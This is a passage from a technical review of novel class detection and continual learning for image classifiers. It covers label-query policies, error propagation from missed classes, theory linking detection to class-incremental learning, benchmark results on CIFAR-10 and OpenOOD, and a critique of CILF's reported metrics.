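On the CIFAR-10 stream, with 1,000 stored images, CoPE reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary softmax layer trained with cross-entropy and the same memory. The moving prototypes don't account for all of this gain, because CoPE's loss also uses the other images in a batch as temporary prototypes. When De Lange and Tuytelaars removed those, accuracy fell to 41.3%. CoPE receives the true label of every image in the stream and doesn't try to detect novel classes.

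### How many labels to ask for

Take the earlier window of 900 known images, 60 trucks and 40 ships, and suppose the detector flags 80 of the novel images and 45 of the known ones. The number of label queries then depends on the policy:

| Who gets a query | Queries | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every image in the window | 1,000 | The cost |
| Every flagged image | 125 | The 20 missed images stay unlabelled |
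| A fifth of the flagged images | 25 | About ten trucks and six ships to learn from |
| One image per cluster, with four clusters | 4 | Wrong labels in mixed clusters |

ECSMiner used the first policy in the experiments on photographs. Yang and colleagues allow either the second or the third for CILF, and CSIM uses the fourth.

Suppose one of CSIM's clusters contains 30 trucks and 10 cats. The sampled image has a three in four chance of being a truck, which mislabels the 10 cats, and a one in four chance of being a cat, which mislabels the 30 trucks. On average, 15 of the 40 images get the wrong label. Asking about three images and using the majority label lowers that average only to about 13. The 10 cats are still mislabeled when the majority label is "truck", so a purer cluster would help more than extra queries.

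Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, argue that in general the system can't do without people, because someone has to name the new classes and check whether the flags were right. They add that any detection error will carry over into the learning phase. In their own work, they avoid the issue by assuming that labelled training data are given for each new class.

### Following one missed class

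A false alarm does little lasting harm if the system requests a label for every image it flags. The correction takes one label, which also gives the network a fresh example of an old class. The system requests no label for a novel image it misses, so that image keeps its wrong label. The effect of this error depends on whether the system trains on its own predictions.

CSIM does, because it stores images that it classifies with a probability above 0.99. If it misses a new class, the error can grow as follows:

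1. Trucks arrive, and the network confidently classifies many of them as automobiles. Nobody sees these images.
2. CSIM stores some of them in its memory of automobiles. Suppose 40 of the 200 images there are now trucks.
3. The next round of training pulls trucks and automobiles together, so later trucks look even more like automobiles and more of them enter the memory.
4. Eventually CSIM flags some unusual trucks, and a person labels them. The network now trains on trucks under two names.

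If the memory holds 160 trucks labelled "truck" and 40 similar ones labelled "automobile", the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives such an image a probability of 0.8 for truck. Its confidence on ordinary trucks then stays low. Because of these early misses, a detector based on confidence may later flag trucks as novel although they are now a known class. CSIM replaces its oldest images first, so the mislabelled ones eventually disappear if no new ones are added.

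CILF is better protected against wrong pseudo-labels because it updates the network from the previous time step using only images with true labels. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore affect only the copy fine-tuned for clustering. The prototypes might still carry an error over, because missed trucks in the automobile cluster pull the automobile prototype slightly towards them during clustering. It is unclear from the printed algorithm whether the update starts from these shifted prototypes or the earlier ones. In either case, CILF learns nothing about trucks from this window and is likely to miss the next ones too.

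CILF's procedure doesn't include random checks of unflagged images, though a few would often reveal such a failure. If 60 of 900 unflagged images show trucks, a person who looks at 25 of the 900 at random has about an 82% chance of finding at least one truck.

### Does learning new classes require detecting them?

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, prove a close connection between detection and class-incremental learning, in which a single network has to recognise a growing list of classes. They call each group of classes that the network learns together a task. Suppose task 1 is cats and dogs and task 2 is trucks and ships. The probability of "truck" is then a product:

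p(truck) = p(truck, given task 2) × p(task 2)

The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task prediction. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of "truck" is their product, 0.72. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cross-entropy losses of the two factors, 0.11 and 0.22, add up to a total loss of 0.33. Improving either factor therefore reduces the total loss.

The results of Aljundi and colleagues suggest how much harder the second factor can make the problem. They taught networks 200 ImageNet classes in ten stages. Given the stage each test image came from, a ResNet with distillation reached an average accuracy of 69% and lost only 3.5 points to forgetting. A stream never supplies that information. Without it, when networks had to choose among all the classes learned so far, the methods tested reached only 26% to 33%, even with 25 or 50 stored images per class.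 The methods differed between the two settings, so the stage information doesn't explain the whole gap.

The connection to detection is that a task can have its own detector, which gives the probability that an image belongs to that task. Kim and colleagues show that good task prediction and good detectors imply each other:

- **From task prediction to detectors.** If the network gives the correct task a probability of 0.8, that number can serve as the detector's output for the task. Every other task then gets at most 0.2, so no detector has a higher loss than the task prediction.
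- **From detectors to task prediction.** Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives a probability for each task. If the detectors' losses approach zero, so does the loss of the task prediction.

They also prove that a good class-incremental network always contains good detectors. If the network gives "truck", a class in task 2, a probability of 0.72, the probabilities of all the classes in task 2 add up to at least 0.72, and this sum can be the output of task 2's detector. Good within-task prediction and good detection are therefore necessary as well as sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

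The second direction gets harder as the number of tasks grows. With two tasks, detectors that each assign probability 0.9 to the right answer give a task prediction of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ten tasks, the detectors for the nine other tasks contribute 0.1 each, and the task prediction falls to 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. To get back to 0.9, each detector would have to assign a probability of about 0.012 to the wrong answer.

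The theorem assumes that no image belongs to two classes or two tasks. It also describes a network that has already been trained, so it doesn't show how to avoid forgetting. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023), a later paper, proves that class-incremental learning is possible in principle, but the proof requires out-of-distribution detection to be learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that this isn't true in general.

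More importantly for streams, the detectors in the 2022 theorem only have to separate the learned tasks from each other. A network could meet the condition for cats, dogs, trucks and ships and still classify every frog as a cat. The 2023 extension describes this as "closed-world" detection and generalises the theorem to "open-world" detection, which includes classes the network has never learned. But Kim and colleagues define open-world continual learning to include detecting such classes, so it is unsurprising that it requires good detection.

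Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) object in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that an ordinary detector isn't the best tool even for the closed-world problem, because the system has stored images from the other tasks and can use them. Information about the other group helps, as in the earlier example of two bell curves, but a system has no such information about a class that has yet to arrive.

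### How updates change detection

In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how well networks detect unfamiliar images as they learn more classes. They combined 15 detectors with four class-incremental learning methods and trained the networks on CIFAR-100, adding ten classes at a time in the main experiment. The unfamiliar images came from six other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and one of house numbers.

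Detection worsened mainly during the early updates and then levelled off, while classification accuracy kept falling. The networks had lower confidence on images of old classes than on many unfamiliar images, so the detectors flagged old classes as unknown. The networks also tended to assign unfamiliar images to the newest classes with high confidence. Both biases probably come from imbalanced training data, which includes all the images of a new class but only the few kept in memory for an old one.

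To counter this, Miao and colleagues trained an extra output layer that adjusts the energy of old classes, new classes and artificial unfamiliar images made by blending images of two new classes. With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, this raised the average AUROC from 0.704 for the ordinary energy score to 0.742, the best result for iCaRL. The adjusted score still ranks about a quarter of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

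*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with more than 450 combinations. Its setup is closer to a real stream because the unfamiliar images are from CIFAR-100 classes that the network will learn later. The table gives results for ten steps of ten classes each. Accuracy is for all classes after the last step, forgetting is in percentage points, and AUROC is for the softmax score, averaged over the steps.

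| Update method | Accuracy | Forgetting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all images so far | 70.5% | 4.5 | 0.745 |
| BiC: memory, with a correction for the bias towards new classes | 45.2% | 17.8 | 0.647 |
| iCaRL: memory, distillation and prototypes | 44.3% | 11.5 | 0.628 |
| DynamicER: memory, with a network that grows at each step | 40.4% | 31.6 | 0.583 |
| Plain replay of 2,000 stored images | 33.7% | 37.1 | 0.648 |
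| LwF: distillation without a memory | 25.6% | 37.9 | 0.613 |

Limited access to old images lowers AUROC by about 10 to 16 points. However, even retraining on all the images gives an AUROC of only 0.745, so forgetting isn't the main reason detection is hard on CIFAR-100. Less forgetting doesn't guarantee better detection either. Plain replay forgets twice as much as BiC but detects novel classes equally well, and DynamicER detects them worse than LwF despite its much higher accuracy. The 2022 theorem is therefore a poor guide to detecting classes the network hasn't learned, though these results don't contradict it, because it concerns separating learned tasks.

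Simple scores based on the network's outputs, such as softmax and energy, were the most reliable across update methods. Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax usually did much worse. This may be partly because Gupta and colleagues added statistics for each new group of classes without recomputing the old ones, so the old class means inevitably became outdated. They suggest that detectors could make better use of the stored images.

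The one exception was Mahalanobis distance, which worked best with iCaRL, where it did 12% better than even the network that had retrained on everything. This is encouraging for CILF, which also combines a memory, distillation and prototypes, though the benchmark didn't include CILF.

### Systems that join the steps

Several recent projects try to cover the whole process, from detecting unknown data to learning new classes. *OpenHAIV* (2025) combines out-of-distribution detection, novel class discovery and incremental learning in one framework, on the grounds that earlier methods address only parts of the problem. In *OpenCML*, Parmar and Thakur (2025) first group unknown data into new classes and then learn these one after another. They report a highest average accuracy of 82.54% over four iterations and a minimum of 65.87%. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish failures to discover classes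 from forgetting, which need different remedies.

*COVD* (2026) also starts from networks that already recognise many things, in this case open-vocabulary detectors, which locate objects in an image given their names. The detector has to learn new groups of concepts without access to earlier images. It is then tested on the new concepts, those from earlier updates and everything it could originally find, so forgetting can also damage abilities it had before the stream began. But each step supplies the new concepts and their training images, so the detector never has to detect by itself that something new has appeared.

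## Comparing detectors on CIFAR-10 and other benchmarks

The published scores for CILF, ODIN and OpenMax don't form a single ranking because the tests differ in where the novel images come from and whether the network keeps learning during testing.

### Streams, fixed splits and second datasets

The standard open-set test divides the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual version for CIFAR-10, in which the network trains on six classes and the other four appear only at test time. Researchers repeat this with five splits and average the AUROCs. In a variant called CIFAR+N, the network trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown images come from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The network doesn't change during the test, so the order of the images doesn't affect the results.

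Out-of-distribution tests usually treat all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and take the unfamiliar images from a second dataset, such as one of house numbers. However, the two datasets can also differ in framing, colour or sharpness, so a detector may tell them apart without responding to the objects.

In a stream test, the network learns between windows. Yang and colleagues build their streams from the CIFAR-10 training images, roughly as follows:

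1. They choose five classes at random and train the network on labelled images of them.
2. They give the method a window of unlabelled images from known classes and one new class. A known class may disappear at random when a window ends.
3. They compare the method's output with the true labels.
4. They reveal the labels of some or all of the images that the method considers novel, and the method updates its network.
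5. They measure forgetting on the official test images, which never enter the stream, and move on to the next window.

All ten classes have appeared after five windows. The version with several novel classes starts with three classes and adds two, then three, then two. The researchers also use MNIST, CIFAR-100 with 50 starting classes, and a smaller version of CIFAR-100, which they call CIFAR-50, with 30 starting classes.

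The result for one window depends on the windows before it, because a method gets no labels for a class it misses. Results also depend on which classes start the stream and the order in which the others arrive. There are 252 ways to choose five starting classes from ten and 120 orders for the rest, which makes 30,240 possible streams. A stream where trucks arrive after automobiles is probably harder than one where frogs arrive after automobiles.

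### Normalized accuracy, forgetting and the open-set curve

A stream method has to name the known images as well as flag the novel ones. Normalized accuracy combines the two. In the usual formula, which Mendes Júnior and colleagues proposed in 2017, it is

λ · (accuracy on known images) + (1 − λ) · (accuracy on novel images)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a window has 900 known and 100 novel images, and a method names 810 of the known images correctly and flags 30 of the novel ones. Its ordinary accuracy is 84%, but with λ = 0.5 its normalized accuracy is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Yang and colleagues describe the measure only in words and don't give their value of λ.

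Their forgetting measure starts from acc(m, n), the accuracy after training stage m on held-out images of the classes that arrived at stage n. They average this over the stages so far and then compare the result with A*, the best accuracy the method reaches with the entire data:

A(m) = (1/m) · sum over n = 1, …, m of acc(m, n)

forgetting = (A* − mean of A(m) over the stages) / A*

The paper's discussion describes forgetting differently, as the gap between the network's highest accuracy so far on a window's classes and its current accuracy. By this description, a network that reaches only 60% accuracy on every class but never gets worse has forgotten nothing, but with A* = 0.9 the formula gives it a forgetting score of 0.33.

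The formula can also miss a real drop in accuracy. Early stages have fewer classes and are usually easier. If the average accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 and finally 0.82, its mean over the five stages is 0.90, and the forgetting score is zero.

The open-set classification rate curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines naming and flagging without fixing a threshold. For each confidence threshold, it plots two shares:

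- on the vertical axis, the share of known images that the network names correctly with a confidence above the threshold
- on the horizontal axis, the share of novel images whose confidence is also above it, which is the miss rate.

The area under the open-set curve is the probability that the classifier labels a random known image correctly and gives it higher confidence than a random novel image. Suppose three known images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the classifier mislabels the second, and two novel images have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. The known image has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Only three of those five pairs include a correctly labelled image, so the area under the open-set curve is 3/6, or 0.5.

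This area is at most the smaller of the AUROC and the accuracy on known images, and at least their sum minus 1. Unlike the AUROC, it can be well below 0.5 even if the detector ranks images better than chance, because the classifier may be poor at classifying the known images.

### CILF's results on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on the starting classes and used the same architecture and training settings for the other deep methods. They ran every experiment five times and report the mean and standard deviation in the tables.

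Four of the competing methods don't use deep networks. Isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine (SVM) are general outlier detectors, LACU-SVM learns from unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, and SENC-MaS is the matrix-sketching method. The deep methods are ODIN, CFO, CPE, and Han and colleagues' deep transfer clustering, which is labelled "DEC" in the CILF tables.

With one novel class per window, the CIFAR-10 results were:

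| Method | Normalized accuracy | Macro F | Micro F | Reported AUROC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | .131 ± .023 | .096 ± .011 | .142 ± .021 | .140 ± .343 | .021 ± .002 |
| One-class SVM | .136 ± .031 | .090 ± .014 | .147 ± .031 | .101 ± .021 | .019 ± .004 |
| LACU-SVM | .141 ± .020 | .096 ± .010 | .148 ± .022 | .068 ± .012 | .029 ± .002 |
| SENC-MaS | .134 ± .033 | .082 ± .013 | .140 ± .036 | .082 ± .026 | .020 ± .001 |
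| ODIN | .194 ± .020 | .156 ± .033 | .188 ± .040 | .185 ± .063 | .012 ± .006 |
| CFO | .202 ± .015 | .167 ± .025 | .304 ± .030 | .162 ± .073 | .010 ± .003 |
| CPE | .250 ± .020 | .281 ± .033 | .299 ± .040 | .193 ± .060 | .007 ± .001 |
| DEC | .245 ± .152 | .261 ± .344 | .289 ± .305 | .190 ± .058 | .009 ± .001 |
| CILF | .288 ± .034 | .302 ± .033 | .310 ± .025 | .255 ± .039 | .006 ± .001 |

With several novel classes per window, they were:

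| Method | Normalized accuracy | Macro F | Micro F | Reported AUROC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | .277 ± .062 | .103 ± .004 | .153 ± .009 | .126 ± .019 | .006 ± .004 |
| One-class SVM | .277 ± .049 | .107 ± .008 | .161 ± .018 | .153 ± .011 | .005 ± .003 |
| LACU-SVM | .274 ± .062 | .098 ± .008 | .144 ± .006 | .158 ± .016 | .004 ± .002 |
| SENC-MaS | .280 ± .050 | .106 ± .002 | .165 ± .012 | .123 ± .006 | .006 ± .002 |
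| ODIN | .304 ± .039 | .243 ± .005 | .193 ± .006 | .145 ± .245 | .013 ± .011 |
| CFO | .287 ± .027 | .363 ± .001 | .212 ± .004 | .214 ± .257 | .008 ± .006 |
| CPE | .401 ± .061 | .339 ± .037 | .367 ± .035 | .255 ± .243 | .011 ± .003 |
| DEC | .398 ± .084 | .302 ± .217 | .231 ± .204 | .217 ± .076 | .009 ± .001 |
| CILF | .422 ± .054 | .407 ± .033 | .442 ± .043 | .261 ± .022 | .005 ± .001 |

The researchers also measured forgetting against five methods that learn but don't detect novel classes. DEN, a network that can grow as it learns, did best of these on CIFAR-10, with forgetting of .007 ± .004 for one novel class per window and .013 ± .005 for several.

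CILF has the highest average in 31 of the 32 comparisons, which span four datasets, four detection measures and two kinds of stream. The exception is the AUROC on CIFAR-50 with several novel classes, where CILF scored .189 and CPE .201, and DEC and ODIN were also slightly ahead of CILF. The comparisons aren't independent, because the measures come from the same runs, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck alone.

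### Which leads are larger than the spread

Many of the individual leads are small. Yang and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 2% on CIFAR-10, but with one novel class, CILF's micro F-measure is only 0.6 percentage points higher than CFO's, a relative improvement of 2%.

CILF leads CPE by .038 in normalized accuracy with one novel class. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the lead is suggestive but could be due to chance. With several novel classes, the lead is .021 and the p-value is about 0.6. The evidence is stronger for CILF's lead in micro F-measure with several novel classes, which is .075 with a p-value of about 0.02. If all the methods ran on the same five streams, comparing them stream by stream would be more precise, but the tables don't include per-stream results.

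DEC's results varied widely, with a macro F-measure of .261 ± .344 for one novel class. An F-measure can't be negative, so five runs can produce this average and spread only if at least one scored above 0.6, which is twice CILF's average. If the printed figures are right, DEC did far better than CILF on some streams and almost completely failed on others. It would be useful to know which classes were novel in the good runs.

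The type of stream also affects the scores more than the choice between CILF and CPE does. Normalized accuracy rises from .288 to .422 for CILF and from .131 to .277 for isolation forest when several new classes arrive together, which should be the harder task. These streams start with fewer known classes and have a different mix of images, so a result from one type of stream can't serve as a reference for the other.

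### AUROCs below chance

All 72 AUROCs in the two CILF experiments are below the chance level of 0.5, and the highest is 0.317, for CILF on MNIST. For comparison, in Hein and colleagues' experiment, ordinary softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.86.

Reversed signs are an obvious possible explanation, but correcting them would overturn the paper's conclusion. On CIFAR-10 with one novel class, CILF's score would change from .255 to .745, and LACU-SVM's from .068 to .932. CILF would then be the worst of the nine methods on all four datasets in the one-class experiment. It also seems unlikely that an older method like LACU-SVM detects novel photographs well enough to score .932.

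Yang and colleagues more likely used a different measure. They say their AUROC treats the task as a combination of novelty detection and multi-class recognition. This would fit the area under the open-set classification rate curve better than an ordinary AUROC, and a weak classifier could lower that area to .255. Alternatively, they may have counted windows without a novel class, for which the AUROC is undefined, as zero in the averages. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right, so it isn't safe to compare these numbers with AUROCs from other work or treat them as the probability of ranking a novel image above a known one.

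Normalized accuracy has a similar problem. A method that flags every image gets all the novel images right and all the known ones wrong, so it scores 1 − λ. A method that never flags anything but classifies 80% of the known images correctly scores 0.8λ. For any λ, at least one of these trivial methods scores 0.44 or more, which is higher than both of CILF's scores on CIFAR-10 (0.288 and 0.422).

An innocent explanation may be that the measure also requires each novel image to be put in the right group. Flagging every image as novel would then no longer get a full score when several novel classes arrive together. This requirement matters less when each window has only one novel class. Either the methods classified far fewer than 80% of the known images correctly, or the measure isn't the usual normalized accuracy.

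### Claims about forgetting and the added clustering step

Yang and colleagues say that CILF forgets least in streams with one novel class and in streams with several. Their table for one novel class supports this, except that CILF ties with CPE on CIFAR-100. With several novel classes, however, LACU-SVM has a lower forgetting score than CILF on CIFAR-10 (.004 against .005), and CPE has a lower one on CIFAR-100 (.005 against .008).

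Forgetting is measured relative to A*, and each method presumably has its own A*, so a method that performs poorly even with all the data can get a near-perfect forgetting score. LACU-SVM's low score therefore doesn't show that it is a good classifier. If the methods shared one A*, isolation forest, with a score of .006, would be almost as accurate as CILF on the held-out images. Isolation forest is also the only competing method that can't learn from the new labels, so it has little opportunity to forget.

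CILF's forgetting score is hard to reconcile with its normalized accuracy. A score of .006 means that its average accuracy on held-out images was within 1% of what it achieves with all the data, which should be high for a ResNet-18. Yet its normalized accuracy on the same kind of stream was .288. Forgetting is measured after the network has learned from true labels, and normalized accuracy is measured before. The gap could mean that clustering with pseudo-labels makes the network much worse at classifying known images, but we can't tell because the tables don't separate accuracy on known images from accuracy on novel ones.

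The comparison also puts some rival methods at a disadvantage. Isolation forest, ODIN and CFO only decide whether an image is novel, so the researchers clustered both the known and the novel images to divide them into classes. But ODIN runs on an ordinary classifier, which can already sort known images into their classes. If the clusters replaced the classifier's labels, as the description suggests, ODIN lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to its novelty score. Even if ODIN detected novel images perfectly, its normalized accuracy would fall if the clustering put a quarter of the known images in the wrong class.

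No experiment in the preprint isolates the effect of the curriculum. The researchers vary the weights of the triplet and prototype terms and the share of flagged images that people label. More labels improved the results, as expected. To test the curriculum, they would have to run CILF with the same prototypes and losses but present the images in random order. Without that comparison, CILF's lead could come from the triplet loss, from the weights in the first clustering, or from choosing the number of classes during training, while most rivals cluster afterwards.

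Yang and colleagues published a journal version online in September 2021, and the 2023 print issue lists one more author. The journal abstract describes the same method and doesn't mention an ablation or a new definition of the measures. The criticisms here apply to the figures and definitions in the 2020 preprint.

### OpenOOD and the current ranking of scores

Comparisons of detectors on fixed test sets have had similar problems. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from CILF's, put more than 30 methods into one codebase because earlier comparisons were often unfair and inconclusive. Its first version had a serious flaw. The unfamiliar images for training shared some classes with those for testing, so detectors that trained on them could learn the supposedly unknown classes in advance.

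The CIFAR-10 benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses all 50,000 training images for training and sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning. The unfamiliar images are divided into a "near" group, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and a "far" group of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because they overlap with the known classes.

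Developers tune a detector on 1,000 other Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test. This partly solves the problem with ODIN, whose developers chose its settings separately for each unfamiliar dataset. However, the tuning images still come from the same collection as one of the test sets, so they may share its image quality and style.

The benchmark's "false positive rate at 95%" can mean different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar images as the positives, so their figure is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images. In Liu and colleagues' tests of energy, the known images were the positives, so the figure was the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The AUROC is the same under either choice, provided higher scores indicate the class treated as positive.

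No method won on every dataset, and *OpenOOD*'s public leaderboard gives an idea of how often the leader changes. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) selected detectors that need no retraining and ranked first or second on at least one dataset, which left 11, including ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and softmax with a tuned temperature. Five of the 11 use distances in the embedding. The 11 don't include plain softmax confidence or plain energy, though two of them build on energy.

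The ranking seems reproducible when the setup stays the same. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reran a range of scores with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and the order broadly matched that of *OpenOOD v1.5*. This is evidence against coding errors in the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the order would hold if the network were trained differently. *RankOOD* (2025) notes that such scores depend heavily on the quality and calibration of the underlying classifier, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that many performed worse when the training method changed.

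Progress is also slower on unfamiliar images that resemble known classes, which matter most for novel class detection. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scoring methods applied after training often plateau on these images.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also includes a test relevant to streams, called "full-spectrum" detection, which adds altered images of known classes that the detector should still accept. Zhang and colleagues found this considerably harder for every current approach, which agrees with Oda's result that common scores can't distinguish a new class from a change in lighting. Zhang and colleagues also found that data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, helped in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

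Standard detection benchmarks still don't simulate a stream, in which unfamiliar classes later become known. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly fix the known and unfamiliar data in advance.

### Better classifiers make simple scores competitive

The classifier may explain some of the difference between a new detector and an old baseline. Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the standard open-set datasets with ordinary cross-entropy and softmax confidence, and with two versions of ARPL, a more complex method. ARPL learns points that represent what each class is not, and flags an image if it lies close to all of them. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC for unknown ones at 0.95.

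Part of this correlation must come from the datasets. MNIST is easy and Tiny ImageNet is hard for both tasks, so pooling them would produce a correlation even if better training had no effect on detection. The ImageNet results are more informative because all the networks had the same known classes. The researchers chose 1,000 unknown classes that closely resembled the known ones and another 1,000 that didn't. Across very different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

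One vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its pretraining data included some of the "unknown" classes. Such overlap can inflate other results too.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the simple baseline's training by using more epochs (600), stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. They also scored each image by its largest logit instead of its softmax confidence, and a low score suggests a novel image. Like energy, this score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

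The improved baseline set new records on four of the six standard benchmarks. The same training also improved ARPL, but the remaining difference between ARPL and the baseline was negligible. Much of the apparent advantage of complex detectors had come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

The researchers explain the link through calibration. A perfectly calibrated network is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest for such a network, so a network with a lower test error is probably better calibrated, which makes its low confidence a more reliable warning. However, calibration concerns only images of known classes, so a network can be perfectly calibrated on cats and deer and still label every dog "cat" with 99% confidence.

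Better training doesn't guarantee better detection, but any new method should have to beat a well-trained baseline. CILF's comparison leaves out plain softmax confidence and the largest logit. Gupta and colleagues found simple output scores like these the most reliable across different ways of updating a network, which is another reason to include them. CILF's networks also had only 20 epochs of initial training. Every deep method got the same short training, which was fair in one sense but may have favoured methods that learn compact classes quickly.

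### What a fair stream comparison would hold constant

*OpenCIL* is a useful starting point because Miao and colleagues tested every detector with every incremental learner, but the network never learns the unfamiliar images as new classes. In a test of novel class detection, the network must later learn the images that arrive as novel, and the labels available to it should depend on what the detector flagged.

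All methods would have to run on the same streams, with the same classes, order and number of images per window, and there would have to be many more than five streams. Given the spreads Yang and colleagues report for several novel classes, a study would need roughly 120 streams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of .021 in normalized accuracy. Comparing the methods stream by stream would probably reduce this number. The streams should include both similar and dissimilar novel classes. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes affected detection much more than "openness", an older measure of difficulty based only on their number.

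All detectors should also start from the same network, with the same pretraining and enough training to make the simple scores competitive. Methods with their own loss, such as CILF, need a separately trained network, but it should have the same architecture, data and training time.

*Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) warns that ignoring memory budgets can make comparisons unfair, and recommends aligning them. The budget should include stored networks as well as stored images. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so 2,000 of them take about 6 megabytes. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take 44 megabytes at four bytes each, as much as about 14,000 images. A method that permanently keeps an extra copy of its network therefore has a large advantage over one that keeps only 2,000 images, unless the second method can store more images to use the same amount of memory.

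A comparison should also give each detector the same number of label queries and let it select which images people label. Suppose one detector flags 200 images in a window, another flags 50, and people label every flagged image. The first detector gets four times as many labels and may learn the new class better even if most of its flags were false alarms. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the flagged images people labelled for their main tables.

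Methods that don't group novel images themselves should all use the same clustering step, and either all or none should receive the true number of classes. Detectors that already have a classifier should keep that classifier's labels for known images. Developers should choose thresholds and other settings on classes that never appear in the test streams, as in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

The results should include each window's miss rate and false-alarm rate, measured before anyone answers a label query, along with the accuracy on known images. For windows with a novel class, they should also include an ordinary AUROC. The same table should include flagging everything and flagging nothing as baselines. Forgetting should be measured as the drop from each class's best earlier accuracy and reported next to the final accuracy, so that a method doesn't look stable just because it learned little.

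Two extra runs would separate the effects of detection and learning. The first would replace each method's detector with a perfect one, so that any remaining errors come from the update. The second would give every method the same labelled images after each window, regardless of which images it flagged, so that differences in detection do not affect what the network learns. For CILF, a third run with the images in random order would measure the effect of the curriculum.
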